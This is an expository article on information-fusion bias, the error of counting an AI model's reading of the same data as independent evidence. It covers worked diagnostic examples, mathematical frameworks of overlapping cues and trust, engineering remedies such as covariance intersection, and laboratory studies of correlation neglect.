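# Information-fusion bias: when people take an AI's reading of the same data as independent evidence

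## What the mistake is, shown on one diagnosis

Information-fusion bias is the error of treating a model's output as independent evidence when that output rests on data the person has already weighed. The person counts the shared evidence twice, once through their own reading and once through the model's, and ends up more confident than the data warrant. The error can arise whenever someone forms a view from some data and then looks at a model's prediction from the same data. Doctors reading scans are the usual example, and fact-checkers and forecasters often work in a similar way.

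Suppose a clinician looks at a chest X-ray and suspects a rare disease, and then a model given the same X-ray flags the same disease. The clinician is probably right to feel a little surer, but becomes more confident than the model's agreement justifies.

### One flag

The numbers in this example come from *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026). One patient in a thousand (0.1%) has the disease. The clinician, working alone, flags 70% of the patients who have it and wrongly flags 1% of those who do not. The model, working alone, has the same rates.

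The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. Before anyone looks at the X-ray, the odds of disease are 1 to 999. The clinician's flag is 70 times as probable in a sick patient as in a healthy one (70% against 1%), and this multiple is called its likelihood ratio. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* gives the rule that the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

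1/999 × 70 = 70/999 ≈ 0.07

That is a probability of about 6.5%, even though the clinician finds 70% of cases. Among 100,000 patients, 100 are sick, and the clinician flags 70 of them. The clinician also flags 999 of the 99,900 healthy patients, so false alarms outnumber correct flags by about fourteen to one.

### Two flags

If the model's flag counts as a separate piece of evidence, it also has a likelihood ratio of 70. The odds become 70 × 70 / 999, or about 4.9 to 1, and the probability of disease rises to 83%. Amin and colleagues meant this calculation for a clinician who relies on bedside observation and an AI system that relies on historical patterns and laboratory tests. In that case the calculation is correct because the clinician contributes private information, meaning things the model does not know, and the two flags together might justify treatment when neither would alone.

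The second multiplication needs a licence, though, and the licence is conditional independence. Two sources are conditionally independent if, once the truth is fixed, knowing one tells you nothing more about the other. With D for the patient's true state, C for the clinician's reading and M for the model's:

P(M | C, D) = P(M | D)

Salinas and Stanford (2024), in *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes*, illustrate this with a woman called Carol and her dog. Carol is home more often after six, and the dog barks less when she is home, so the barking and the hour are related. But for anyone who already knows whether Carol is home, the hour doesn't help predict the barking, so each clue can count in full. The probability that she is home is 0.4 before any clue, 0.6 given either clue alone (it is past six, or the dog is quiet), and 0.77 given both.

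Two sources can be conditionally independent and still tend to agree. In the bedside case, the model flags about 1% of all patients but 5.5% of those the clinician has flagged, because the flagged group contains more sick people. This correlation is harmless, but one that remains among patients who are all healthy, or all sick, is harmful.

When a clinician and a program read the same X-ray, they can easily make the same mistake. An old scar that looks like disease to the clinician may well trigger the program too. In the extreme case, the program flags exactly the patients the clinician flags. Tested alone, it still flags 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones. But among patients the clinician has already flagged, it flags everyone, sick or healthy, so its likelihood ratio is 100% over 100%, or 1, and the probability of disease stays at 6.5%. A clinician who multiplies the odds by 70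 anyway ends up at 83%.

Most real models presumably fall somewhere between copying the clinician's reading and being independent of it. In an invented example, among the patients the clinician has flagged, the model flags 90% of the sick and 50% of the healthy. The likelihood ratio is then 1.8, so the odds of disease are 126/999 and the probability is about 11%. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes how, when two tests are positively dependent, the second finds more of the sick among patients who tested positive on the first and fewer among those who tested negative. If the model in the example finds 70% of all sick patients, it can find only 23% of those the clinician missed.

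Per 100,000 patients, of whom 100 are sick, the two flags coincide like this:

| How the model relates to the clinician | Sick, both flags | Healthy, both flags | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the clinician's reading | 70 | 999 | 6.5% |
| Partial overlap (illustration) | 63 | about 500 | 11% |
| Conditionally independent | 49 | about 10 | 83% |

On its own, the model is equally accurate in every row, so a validation study that gave only the 70% and the 1% would not show which row applies. Amin and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks. A model can score higher by getting better at using evidence the expert already has, without becoming much more useful as an assistant.

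In every row, the clinician and the model both flag roughly similar numbers of sick patients, but the number of healthy patients they both flag rises from 10 to 500 to 999. Their agreement becomes weaker evidence of disease because they share more false alarms.

Dependence does not always matter this much. When Salinas and Stanford simulated repeated diagnostic tests with correlated results, the independence formula became less accurate as the correlation and the number of tests increased, but it remained a reasonable approximation under some conditions. Dependence matters more here because the disease is rare. Healthy patients outnumber the sick by 999 to 1, so even a modest rate of shared false alarms produces far more false positives than true ones.

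### How surprising is the second flag?

The clinician therefore needs the model's likelihood ratio among patients whose X-rays look like this one's. Nyrup and Robinson's *Explanatory pragmatism* (2022) puts the idea in terms of surprise. In its example, a model predicts, largely from brain scans, whether an unconscious patient will recover, and the doctor also orders a blood test for an enzyme that correlates with recovery. If the brain activity behind the model's prediction also produces the enzyme, seeing both signs together is less surprising and confirms less. If the enzyme comes from a separate process, the agreement might justify a good deal more confidence.

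A flag is strong evidence when, given what the person has already seen, it would be much more surprising in a healthy patient than in a sick one. If the model would probably flag the shadow on the X-ray even if the patient were healthy and the shadow misleading, the flag adds little.

Doctors rarely know how much two pieces of evidence depend on each other. Nyrup and Robinson point out that researchers could measure the correlation between any two kinds of evidence, but that there are soon too many combinations for this to be feasible. Knowledge of the underlying biology can help doctors judge which pieces of evidence are likely to depend on each other. When a clinician and a model read the same image, their readings are very likely to be dependent to some degree, but it is hard to say how much.

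The same question affects how a clinician should interpret a model's failure to flag the patient. In the illustration, among patients the clinician has flagged, the model fails to flag 10% of those with the disease and 50% of those without it. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.2, which lowers the probability of disease from 6.5% to 1.4%. A clinician who assumed independence would use a ratio of 30% to 99% and lower the probability only to 2.1%. In this example, overlap makes the model's agreement weaker evidence than independence would imply, and its disagreement stronger evidence.

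### What agreement is still worth

Amin and colleagues say that a model adds almost no value for an expert if it mainly summarises the same X-ray the expert is reading, though it may still help a non-expert. This is a limiting case, and there are two reasons to expect the model to add somewhat more in practice.

One is that a tired clinician may flag the wrong thing. A program does not tire, so its agreement makes such a slip less likely. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* gives some sense of how often software and a reader disagree about the same images. Of 3,902 examinations in an emergency radiology department, 176 showed bleeding inside the skull. The algorithms flagged 24 bleeds that the first radiologist missed. A second radiologist caught 16 of them and missed the other eight, which suggests that many were visible enough and the first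 radiologist had overlooked them. These were missed bleeds, not false alarms, so they bear on the value of agreement only indirectly, but they do show that the software wasn't simply copying the first radiologist.

The other reason is that a model may respond to features of an image that people do not use. Whether it does depends largely on its training. According to *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software for detecting inflammation around the roots of teeth, a model trained on readers' labels may miss the same hard-to-see lesions that those readers miss, while one trained on independently verified labels may detect them.

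*A Multiphase CT-Based Integrated Deep Learning Framework for Rectal Cancer Detection* compared radiologists with a model on the staging of tumours. The two agreed in 35 cases, about three quarters of the total, and pathology confirmed their reading in 33 of those (94.3%). The radiologists made eight errors in all, so they were right in about 83% of cases overall and more often when the model agreed. But the sample is tiny, and some of the gap may come from easy cases that everyone gets right. A radiologist who can see that a case is easy has already taken that into account.

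### Counting twice is not the same as trusting too much

Double counting is easy to confuse with giving a model's output the wrong weight. Automation bias means giving that output too much weight relative to one's own judgement, and automation neglect means giving it too little.

Automation bias is easiest to see when the model is wrong and the person defers to it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A person who double counts may not change their answer, but because the model's reading matches their own, they become more confident than they should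 be.

Anchoring is the influence of a figure on the judgements that follow it. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) treats it as placing too much weight on the AI's prediction and correspondingly less on the data and prior belief. Its mathematical model assumes that the person perceives the data and the AI's output independently, so the anchoring weight cannot isolate a mistake about overlap between them. The two errors also differ in timing. Anchoring on an AI's prediction requires seeing it before settling on an answer, whereas a clinician can reach a firm view of the X-ray first, look at the AI's reading second, and still double count.

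Moving towards a model's prediction is not always a bias. Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, discusses an experiment in which workers heard that a model was 85% accurate when it was about 60% accurate on the main task. A worker who believed the 85% figure had a good reason to follow the model's predictions.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, fit the weighting errors and the overlap error into one equation. They work in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up instead of multiplying. In words, the equation is:

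log-odds after both readings = d × (log-odds after the person's own reading) + b × (log of the model's likelihood ratio)

For an ideal reasoner, b and d both equal 1, and the likelihood ratio is conditional on what the person has already seen. Automation bias means b is larger than d, and automation neglect means b is smaller. Signal dependence neglect is an error in the likelihood ratio itself. The person uses the model's likelihood ratio for patients in general, as if their own reading had no bearing on it.

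A person can get both the weight and the ratio wrong, because they are separate terms. The clinician's log-odds after reading the X-ray are −2.66 (in natural logarithms). With the partial overlap assumed in the illustration, the model's flag should add the logarithm of 1.8, or 0.59, which gives the 11%. If the clinician distrusts the model and gives its flag only half weight, but uses a ratio of 70 instead of 1.8, the flag adds half the logarithm of 70, or 2.12. The total is then −0.53, a probability of 37%. This clinician has both underweighted the model and double counted, and the resulting probability is more than three times the correct one. The two errors would cancel if the weight were about one seventh.

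Agarwal and colleagues found this combination in professional radiologists. By Moehring's own account, in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), the radiologists responded too little to the AI and also failed to allow for the information it duplicated from their own reading.

### Names for the error

Information fusion is an engineering term for combining the reports of several sensors or other sources. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, call double counting a long-standing failure mode in this field. They mention a remedy from tracking, where methods that merge tracks from different sensors account for the noise they have in common. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, note that the inadvertent reuse of the same information is also called data incest.

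Researchers who study human judgement mostly use the term "correlation neglect" for the general error of treating related sources as independent, whether the sources are people or machines. Amin and colleagues use it for the error of treating AI recommendations as independent of what one already knows. They measure the overlap as the share of the model's evidence that the person already has.

Agarwal and colleagues use a broader term, signal dependence neglect, for any failure to allow for the link between the person's evidence and the model's. Correlation neglect is one example, but the term also covers cases in which a belief moves in the wrong direction. Suppose a clinician flags a patient, and the model gives that patient a 2% probability of disease. That is twenty times the prevalence among patients at large, so taken alone it makes disease more likely. But if the sick patients whom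 the clinician flags usually score far higher, and the healthy ones often score about 2%, the score is evidence that this patient is well.

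## Mathematical models of overlapping evidence

The X-ray example used an invented degree of dependence between the clinician and the AI model. Researchers at MIT and Northwestern University have since built two mathematical frameworks that define this dependence and calculate the harm it causes. In February 2026, Amin and colleagues considered a person who estimates a quantity, such as the width of a tumour. Nine months later, in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) considered yes-or-no decisions and added a measure of how much the person trusts the AI model.

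### A common pool of cues

Amin and colleagues imagine a pool of cues, each a small piece of evidence about the quantity in question. A cue equals the true value plus a random error, and the errors of different cues are independent. The person has some of the cues and averages them. The model has some too, and reports its own average. The overlap, λ, is the share of the model's cues that the person already has:

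λ = cues that both have / cues that the model has

Suppose the person has 20 cues and the model has 10, of which 9 are among the person's 20. Then λ is 0.9. The 11 cues that only the person has are private information. They don't affect λ, which measures only the share of the model's evidence that the person already has.

The precision of an estimate is one divided by its variance, so an average of 20 cues is twice as precise as an average of 10. Write h for the precision of the person's average and m for the model's, in units that make h = 1 and m = 0.5. The model's average then splits into a part that the person's own average predicts and a part that is new:

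model's average = λ × (person's average) + (1 − λ) × (new part)

Given the truth, the new part is independent of the person's average, so a careful person can count it in full. Its precision is:

n = (1 − λ)² / (1/m − λ²/h)

In the example, n is about 0.008. A single cue has a precision of 0.05, so the model adds about a sixth of a cue's precision, even though it has one cue that the person lacks. Someone who could pick out that tenth cue would gain all of its precision. The person loses the rest because the model reports only an average, and they cannot subtract their own nine cues cleanly from it without knowing which nine were included.

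An older formula, which Shao and colleagues quote, gives the same answer when the sources are equally precise. If k sources have normally distributed errors with correlation ρ, they provide as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent sources. Two equally good readers who share half their cues provide as much information as 1.33 independent readers, and at 90% overlap this falls to 1.05.

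### What seeing the model's output is worth

The central result in Amin and colleagues is an identity:

gain = value of the new information − cost of misuse

The gain is how much the person's expected loss falls when they see the model's output. The value of the new information is how much it would fall for an ideal reasoner. The loss from misuse is the average loss when the person's answer is scored against the ideal reasoner's answer. The identity holds for Bregman losses, which include squared error and the log loss often used to score probabilities, but not a plain count of right and wrong answers.

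An ideal reasoner is never worse off for seeing the model's output. The gain is larger when the model is more precise, and smaller when their evidence overlaps heavily or the person is already an expert.

A person who neglects the overlap weights the two averages as if they were independent. Let p be the precision of what the person believed before any data, and let T = p + h + m. The person's expected squared error is then:

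1/T + 2λm/T²

The first term is the error the person expects to make, and the second is a penalty for the overlap. With p = 1 and the 20 and 10 cues of the example, the person working alone has an expected squared error of 0.50. After seeing the model's average, they believe the error has fallen to 0.40, but it has risen to 0.544. In the terms of the identity, the new information reduced the error by 0.002 and misusing it added 0.046.

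If λ is below one half, the model's output always helps a person who double counts, however weak the model. If λ is above one half, the output helps only if m is greater than (p + h)(2λ − 1), which is 1.6 in the example. If 90% of the model's cues are among the person's 20, the model can have at most 22 cues, so its precision can be at most about 1.1, which is below 1.6. The person would therefore make better estimates without any model that has this much overlap.

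### Does the overlap shrink as models improve?

Amin and colleagues argue that λ should stay roughly constant as models improve. Suppose a model could in principle draw on 1,000 cues, and the person has 600 of them. An early model picks up 100 cues at random, about 60 of which the person already has. A later model picks up 500, about 300 of which the person already has. The later model brings five times as much new evidence, but also five times as much that the person has already weighed, so λ is about 0.6 for both models.

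Amin and colleagues write that this would fail if the pool grew, for instance because a model that used to receive only the image started to receive laboratory results too, or if people changed what they looked at. Kong and colleagues add that models with different training data, objectives or architectures may draw on the pool differently. Their estimates of λ from a question-answering experiment differ between two language models.

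The argument depends mostly on random sampling, and training is unlikely to work that way. A model that learns from radiologists' labels presumably first picks up what radiologists notice, so its overlap with them would start high and might fall later. A stable λ is a reasonable starting assumption for comparing successive generations of models, but nobody should rely on it without measuring λ.

### Yes-or-no decisions

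In the framework of Kong and colleagues, the truth is either yes or no, and both are equally likely at the start. The person and the model again draw on a common pool of cues. Each side's cues add up to a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of the ratio from the X-ray example. The capabilities h and m are now each side's average log-likelihood ratio in favour of the truth. A person who decides on their own evidence alone is right with probability Φ(√(h/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A capability of 1 gives an accuracy of 76.0%, and 0.5 gives 69.1%.

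The person combines the two readings like this:

final log-odds = u × (person's log-likelihood ratio) + v × (model's log-likelihood ratio)

The weights depend on the person's awareness, α, and trust, β. Awareness is the fraction, from 0 to 1, of the overlap that the person recognises, so someone facing an overlap of λ acts as if it were αλ. Trust scales the weight on the model, and β = 1 is full trust.

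u = (h − αλm) / (h − α²λ²m)

v = β × h(1 − αλ) / (h − α²λ²m)

A person with no awareness has u = 1 and v = β whatever the overlap, which is pure correlation neglect. A person with full awareness and full trust combines the evidence correctly. If the person and the model are equally capable, the correct weights are both 1/(1 + λ), so the person has to give less weight to their own reading as well as to the model's.

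A β below 1 means that the person treats the model's stated probabilities as too extreme. Trust in this sense is not a belief about how good the model is. A weak model's probabilities will already be close to 50%, so someone who accepts them as accurate has no further reason to discount them.

The person's accuracy with the model's help is Φ(r), where:

r = (uh + vm) / √(2(u²h + v²m + 2uvλm))

The last term under the root, 2uvλm, is the extra noise from evidence that enters twice.

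Suppose a person has capability 1, a model has capability 0.5 and their overlap is 0.9, as in the example with 20 and 10 cues. Alone, the person is right 76.0% of the time. Trusting the model fully and ignoring the overlap lowers this to 75.3%, while combining the two judgments correctly would raise it to 76.1%.

The loss comes from counting the shared cues twice. When the person adds the model's evidence to their own, the nine shared cues get double weight, while the person's other eleven and the model's one new cue get single weight. The nine are no more reliable than the rest, so the sum is noisier than it would be with equal weights. It is as accurate as an equally weighted sum of 18.75 cues, fewer than the 20 the person started with.

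The loss is seven cases in a thousand. At this overlap, combining correctly would have gained only one case in a thousand.

### When the person, the team or the model does best

Kong and colleagues derive two thresholds for the model's capability when the person is unaware of the overlap. The person alone does best below the lower threshold, the person and the model together do best between the two (complementarity), and the model alone does best above the upper threshold.

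lower threshold = h × (β + 2λ − 2) / β

upper threshold = h × (2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)) / (4βλ)

If λ is at most 1 − β/2, the lower threshold is zero or negative, so even a very weak model helps. The table gives the range of model capability, as a multiple of the person's, in which the team does best.

| Trust (β) | Any model helps if λ is at most | Team does best at λ = 0.5 | Team does best at λ = 0.9 |
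|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | up to 1.41 | 0.60 to 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.50 | up to 1.62 | 0.80 to 1.07 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 to 1.72 | 0.87 to 1.08 |

The band is narrow when overlap is high, and it shrinks to a single point when overlap is complete. At that point, the person and the model are equally capable and all three options tie.

With full trust, these thresholds match those Amin and colleagues would get for a person with no prior beliefs (p = 0). Prior beliefs make their thresholds stricter, because a person who counts evidence twice also gives too little weight to what they knew beforehand. In their example with p = h = 1, the team is never the best of the three when λ exceeds 0.75.

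The upper threshold exists only because the person combines the readings badly. As the model got stronger, an ideal reasoner would give their own reading less weight, and none once the model had every cue they had. A person who neglects the overlap keeps adding their own reading at full weight, which makes the combined judgment less accurate than the model's alone. Using the table to decide when to hide a weak model's output or let a strong model decide alone requires knowing λ and the person's habits fairly well.

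A stronger model can also make the team less accurate. At an overlap of 0.9 and full trust, raising the model's capability from 0.1 to 0.3 improves the model's own accuracy from 58.8% to 65.1% but lowers the team's from 75.4% to 75.1%. The weaker model does little damage because it barely shifts the person's total, while the stronger one gives double weight to more of the person's cues and adds almost no new information. Above a capability of 0.3, the team's accuracy rises, and it passes the unaided person's when capability reaches 0.8.

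These effects are small. Under the formula, with full trust and even starting odds, double counting leaves accuracy at most about 1.4 percentage points below what the person would achieve alone.

### How distrust can protect

A person who ignores the overlap can make up for it by discounting the model. With capabilities of 1 and 0.5 and an overlap of 0.9, the best level of trust is about 0.18. At that level the person reaches the same 76.1% as someone who understands the overlap perfectly, because the two readings are then weighted in the right proportion. Similarly, the clinician's two errors would have cancelled at a weight of about one seventh.

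The protection works only against models less capable than the person. Kong and colleagues prove that when the model is at least as capable as the person, lowering trust below 1 never improves accuracy, and it can reduce it. With a model of capability 2 and an overlap of 0.1, a person who neglects the overlap but trusts the model fully is right 87.5% of the time. Cutting trust to 0.25 lowers that to 83.1%, below the model's own accuracy of 84.1%.

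So distrust can easily reduce accuracy more than the double counting it guards against. A general rule of scepticism towards models would help some people and hurt others. Choosing the right discount requires some idea of how much the evidence overlaps and how good the model is.

### The same decision with more confidence

If the model is exactly as capable as the person and their evidence overlaps completely, both have the same log-likelihood ratio in every case. A person who adds the two ratios doubles their log-odds. This makes them more confident but keeps their answer on the same side of 50%, so their accuracy does not change. For example, someone who is 80% sure has odds of 4 to 1, and counting the evidence twice raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%.

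Part of this result also holds when the overlap is only partial. When the person and the model are equally capable, double counting does not reduce yes-or-no accuracy at any level of overlap, because correct combining would also give the two readings equal weight. It does make the person's log-odds 1 + λ times as large as they should be. At an overlap of 0.5, someone who should be 80% confident is 89% confident.

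Even in the case where accuracy fell by seven in a thousand, calibration worsened much more. When that person says they are 90% sure, they are right about 80% of the time.

Scoring people's stated probabilities reveals this overconfidence. Kong and colleagues recommend log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, for work in which others act on the stated probability. Someone who says 80% and is right 80% of the time has an average log loss of 0.50. If they say 94% instead, it rises to 0.62. Saying 50% every time would give 0.69, so the inflated figure loses more than half of the improvement their evidence provided. An experiment that recorded only yes-or-no answers would not show the overconfidence, because the answer is the same at 80% and 94%.

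Whether the extra confidence does harm depends on what the person does with it. If they start from even odds and act whenever the probability passes 50%, they make the same choices as they would without double counting. Many decisions have a different threshold because one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose an unnecessary operation is nine times as bad as a missed one. The surgeon should then operate only when the probability that the patient needs it is above 90%. A surgeon who starts from even odds and counts all the evidence twice will report 90% when the correct figure is 75%, and so will operate on some patients whose correct probability is well below the threshold.

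Double counting can also lead to the wrong decision when the probability of disease is low. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as an unnecessary test, the doctor should order the test whenever the probability is above 10%. But if a patient's true probability is 20%, double counting lowers the doctor's estimate to 6%, so the doctor doesn't order the test.

Starting odds also matter. In the rare-disease example, counting the same flag twice pushed the probability above 50%, which a single flag could not do. Kong and colleagues show that if a person who neglects the overlap does no better with the model than without it at even starting odds, they do no better at any other starting odds. The equally capable model that did no harm to decisions at even odds can therefore do harm when the condition is rare.

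### Data incest and a cautious rule

Engineers met the same problem when they began linking sensors into networks. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013) traces the term "data incest" to that field. It describes how agents become overconfident because they do not know the layout of their network and so count one agent's information twice.

Over-counting usually happens because information travels in a loop. In an example from *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013), an agent's estimate travels by two separate paths and returns to the same agent two steps later, where it appears to be new information. Belief propagation, an algorithm used in computer vision and error-correcting codes, also over-counts evidence whenever its network contains loops.

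An agent that knows how a network is connected can sometimes subtract the duplicated evidence. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (2015) describes a small network in which a node adds the estimates from two neighbours and subtracts an earlier estimate that both had already incorporated, which removes the double counting completely. It also describes a network in which exact removal is impossible. A clinician with a model's output usually cannot remove the overlap exactly either, because the output comes with no record of which image features the model used.

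Loops also form between people and language models. Huang and colleagues describe how a model may quote a person's claim, a summary may copy it, and the claim may then return as though it were a separate report. A relayed report adds no evidence, so the correct belief stays the same however many times the claim returns.

When many people consult one model, anyone who counts their opinions as independent counts the same evidence more than once. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses social media users who judge a news story one after another, each seeing the same AI verdict and the earlier users' judgements. If the AI is at least as accurate as a user's own impression, the first user does best to follow it, and so does everyone after. Suppose each user alone would be right 60% of the time and the AI 70%, and ten users in a row agree with the AI. An observer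 who takes them for ten independent judges will be 98% sure of the verdict, but should be only 70% sure, because all ten opinions rest on the one AI signal.

Where engineers do not know how two estimates are related, they can use a rule called covariance intersection. It takes a weighted average of the two precisions, with weights that add up to one, where the independence rule would add the precisions in full:

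combined precision = w × (first precision) + (1 − w) × (second precision)

In an example from *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026), two estimates each have a variance of 1. If they were independent, combining them would halve the variance to 0.5, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1. According to *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023), covariance intersection is guaranteed not to understate the combined estimate's uncertainty, whatever the correlation between the inputs, as long as neither input's uncertainty is understated.

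The guarantee comes with pessimistic results, according to *State Estimation* (2026), because the rule treats all the data as totally correlated and ignores any independent information they contain. For estimates with several components, such as a position on a map, the rule can still combine the strengths of both sources. For a single number, the best it can do is keep the more precise estimate. A clinician who followed the rule would use the more precise of the two readings and would not become more confident if they agreed.

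Counting each source once would be safe, but it undercounts the evidence when the model does contribute something. Shao and colleagues quantify the loss for three agreeing reports from the same source, each right 65% of the time. If the reports' errors are independent, the three should count as three reports. At a correlation of 0.3 they should count as 1.70 reports, and at 0.6 as 1.27. They should count as one only when they are exact copies. Some engineering methods split each estimate's error into a part known to be independent and a part whose correlation is unknown, so that only the second part needs the cautious treatment.

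*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* calls the gap between the cautious answer and the independent one "the price of not knowing the correlation", and a reason to measure that correlation. For hospitals that buy diagnostic software, a cautious rule is likewise a sensible default, but data on how often the software and the staff make the same mistakes would allow a better one.

### Assumptions and limits

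Both frameworks assume that people double count and work out the consequences, so evidence that people do this has to come from experiments.

These frameworks also assume that people use their own cues perfectly and know how capable they and the model are. In the frameworks, a model with complete overlap adds nothing, but in practice it could catch a tired clinician's slips, so the frameworks probably understate the value of a second reading. They may also understate the harm, since a person who misjudges the model's capability can make errors that the formulas leave out.

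In this setup, the AI's output is a single number that captures everything its evidence implies, and the person adds that number to their own. This leaves out much of what happens in practice, such as people reading the AI's explanation and noticing when it is nonsense, or looking at the image again. Kong and colleagues call their linear rule a substantial simplification and leave more complicated reasoning to later work.

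Using a single λ also means applying one value to every case. A program for reading X-rays might overlap almost completely with a radiologist on obvious fractures and very little on faint ones. An average λ could then be too high for some images and too low for others, and a radiologist looking at a particular image would not know which.

In the pool of cues, overlap can only reduce what an AI model adds, which leaves out the cases where the person's knowledge sometimes makes the model's output useful. In one of their proofs, Amin and colleagues construct a case where random noise scrambles the model's answer and the person knows only the noise. Each source alone may be nearly worthless, but together they are informative. A technician who knows that a scanner swapped the left and right labels is in a similar position.

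Kong and colleagues acknowledge that language models do not literally draw cues from a pool, but their formulas require only the joint distribution of the two log-likelihood ratios. Researchers can estimate this distribution if they record the person's unaided judgement, the model's output and the truth for the same cases. To learn how much of the overlap people recognise, they also need the judgement each person makes after seeing the model's output.

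## Laboratory experiments on sources that share information

Economists and psychologists studied how people combine overlapping reports long before AI systems became common advisers. Most of their experiments use simple invented problems, so the researcher controls how much information the sources share and often knows the exact correct answer.

### Four computers and one shared estimate

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked students in Bonn to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally reliable estimate. One group of students saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and the averages of A with B, A with C, and A with D.

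In one round the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows that A reported 12 can work out from the average of 10.5 that B reported 9. The best answer for both groups is 7.75, the average of the four original estimates. Someone who averages the four numbers on the second group's screen gets 9.88, because this gives A's estimate five eighths of the weight instead of a quarter.

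The instructions explained the whole process with a diagram, and students had to pass a quiz that included calculating the averages before they could start. Even so, the median answer in that round was 9.1 in the group that saw averages and 8 in the other. Among the 188 students in the main comparison, the two groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten rounds, each time in the direction of double counting. At the normal stakes, the students who saw averages earned about €2.70 less than the other group, nearly half of what a typical student earned for accuracy.

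Enke and Zimmermann score each student's neglect from 0 (the correct answer) to 1 (a plain average of the numbers on the screen). In the appendix, they report a median of 0.68 among students who saw averages, and 0.65 when they tripled the stakes. Two other versions with modest changes in procedure gave medians of 0.39 and 0.24, so the size of the effect is not very stable.

The medians also don't show that most students scored close to 0 or close to 1. A statistical model with two types of student puts 17% in a group that made almost no error and 83% in a group with an average score of 0.79. Answers in the larger group vary so much that it probably includes some people who were just confused. In Kong and colleagues' framework, awareness of the overlap was mostly near one or near zero, so an average would describe few of the students.

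Students with better school grades and IQ-test scores neglected the overlap less. Tripling the stakes made students spend longer on the problems but did not improve their answers, so effort seems to have mattered little.

### What helps people notice

In a version with only two computers, students saw A's estimate and the average of A and B, and the neglect disappeared. This is a weak test because the average was the correct answer, so students could copy it. A more informative version kept the two computers but gave students three messages built from the same two estimates. The arithmetic was no harder, yet neglect rose by 0.34 on the scale, almost as much as in the main experiment.

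Prompts greatly reduced the median score. It fell to 0.02 when the researchers told students that some rounds would use overlapping messages and others independent ones, and to 0.09 when they hinted that students should think carefully about how the averages arose. Most students could evidently do the calculation once they realized they needed to.

Students handled other distortions well. They corrected for messages that were 1.5 times too large. When a machine added a known constant to each average, they subtracted the constant and then double counted what was left. So they weren't taking every number at face value, and overlap seems harder to spot than plain exaggeration.

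Feedback did not eliminate the bias. Enke and Zimmermann had 288 people trade assets in small markets, half of them with overlapping messages about the assets' value. The traders could watch one another's bids throughout and learned the true value after each round, but the median score among those with overlapping messages was still 0.69.

### Investments that move together

Eyster and Weizsäcker (2016), in *Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice*, looked for the same error in investment decisions. They gave 146 students in Berlin four pairs of problems. Within a pair, the two problems offered the same possible earnings through different assets. In one problem, for example, the four equally likely payoffs in euros were:

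| Asset | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 12 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| F | 12 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Half E, half F | 12 | 18 | 18 | 24 |

A student who dislikes risk should split the money equally between E and F. The twin problem offered E and the ready-made mixture in the last row, so the same student should put everything into the mixture. On average, students put 44% of the money in E. Only one of the 146 students chose equivalent portfolios in all four pairs, and 61% did so in none of them.

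Correlation neglect is one explanation, since someone who thinks that E and the mixture vary independently will want some of each. Simply dividing the money equally between the available assets would produce much the same choices, and in Eyster and Weizsäcker's regressions this habit predicts them better than correlation neglect does. In their best-fitting model with two types of student, 91% ignore correlation and also pay too little attention to how risky each asset is, while the other 9% are close to rational.

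A smaller follow-up separates the two explanations better. Students chose between two fixed portfolios. The first would look better in every respect to anyone who ignored the correlation between the assets. It was also less evenly split, so a habit of equal splitting would favour the second. Of 30 students, 29 chose the first. When the researchers showed the final payoffs directly, leaving no correlation to work out, only 20 of 39 chose it.

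Experiencing assets' returns may help people more than reading a description of them. In *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect*, Weber, Laudenbach and Ungeheuer found that investors neglected correlation when they read a table of joint probabilities but took it into account after drawing sample returns for both assets together. This result is more encouraging than that of the trading experiment, perhaps because each draw showed people how the two assets moved together, while the traders learned only what an asset had been worth.

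### Doctors and witnesses who have read the first report

Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024), in *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, gave 80 people one medical case and one criminal case. In the medical case, a patient had a 10% chance of having a malignant tumour, and two doctors in turn reported one. One doctor was a novice who was right 80% of the time when working alone, and the other was a senior who was right 95% of the time. The second doctor had either read the first's report or knew nothing of it. The criminal case had the same structure, with forensic investigators and a suspect.

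When asked, participants rated the second report as more dependent on the first if the second expert had read the first report (46 on a scale from 0 to 100) than if not (11). But this hardly affected their conclusions. After both reports, they put the probability of a tumour or of guilt at 84% if the second expert had read the first report and 87% if not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

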